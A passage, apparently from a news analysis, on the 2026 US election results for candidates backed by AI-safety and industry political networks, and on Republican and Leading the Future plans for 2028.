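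The winners will still affect how people see the AI safety movement, because most of the new members Public First supported are Democrats. Republicans who might have supported AI rules have seen four of the network's Republican candidates lose, although Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost with industry support.

Some Republicans have drawn a different lesson. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if it wrote Trump's voluntary agreement with AI companies into law. Leading the Future, which still has more than $20 million, says it is also looking to 2028.
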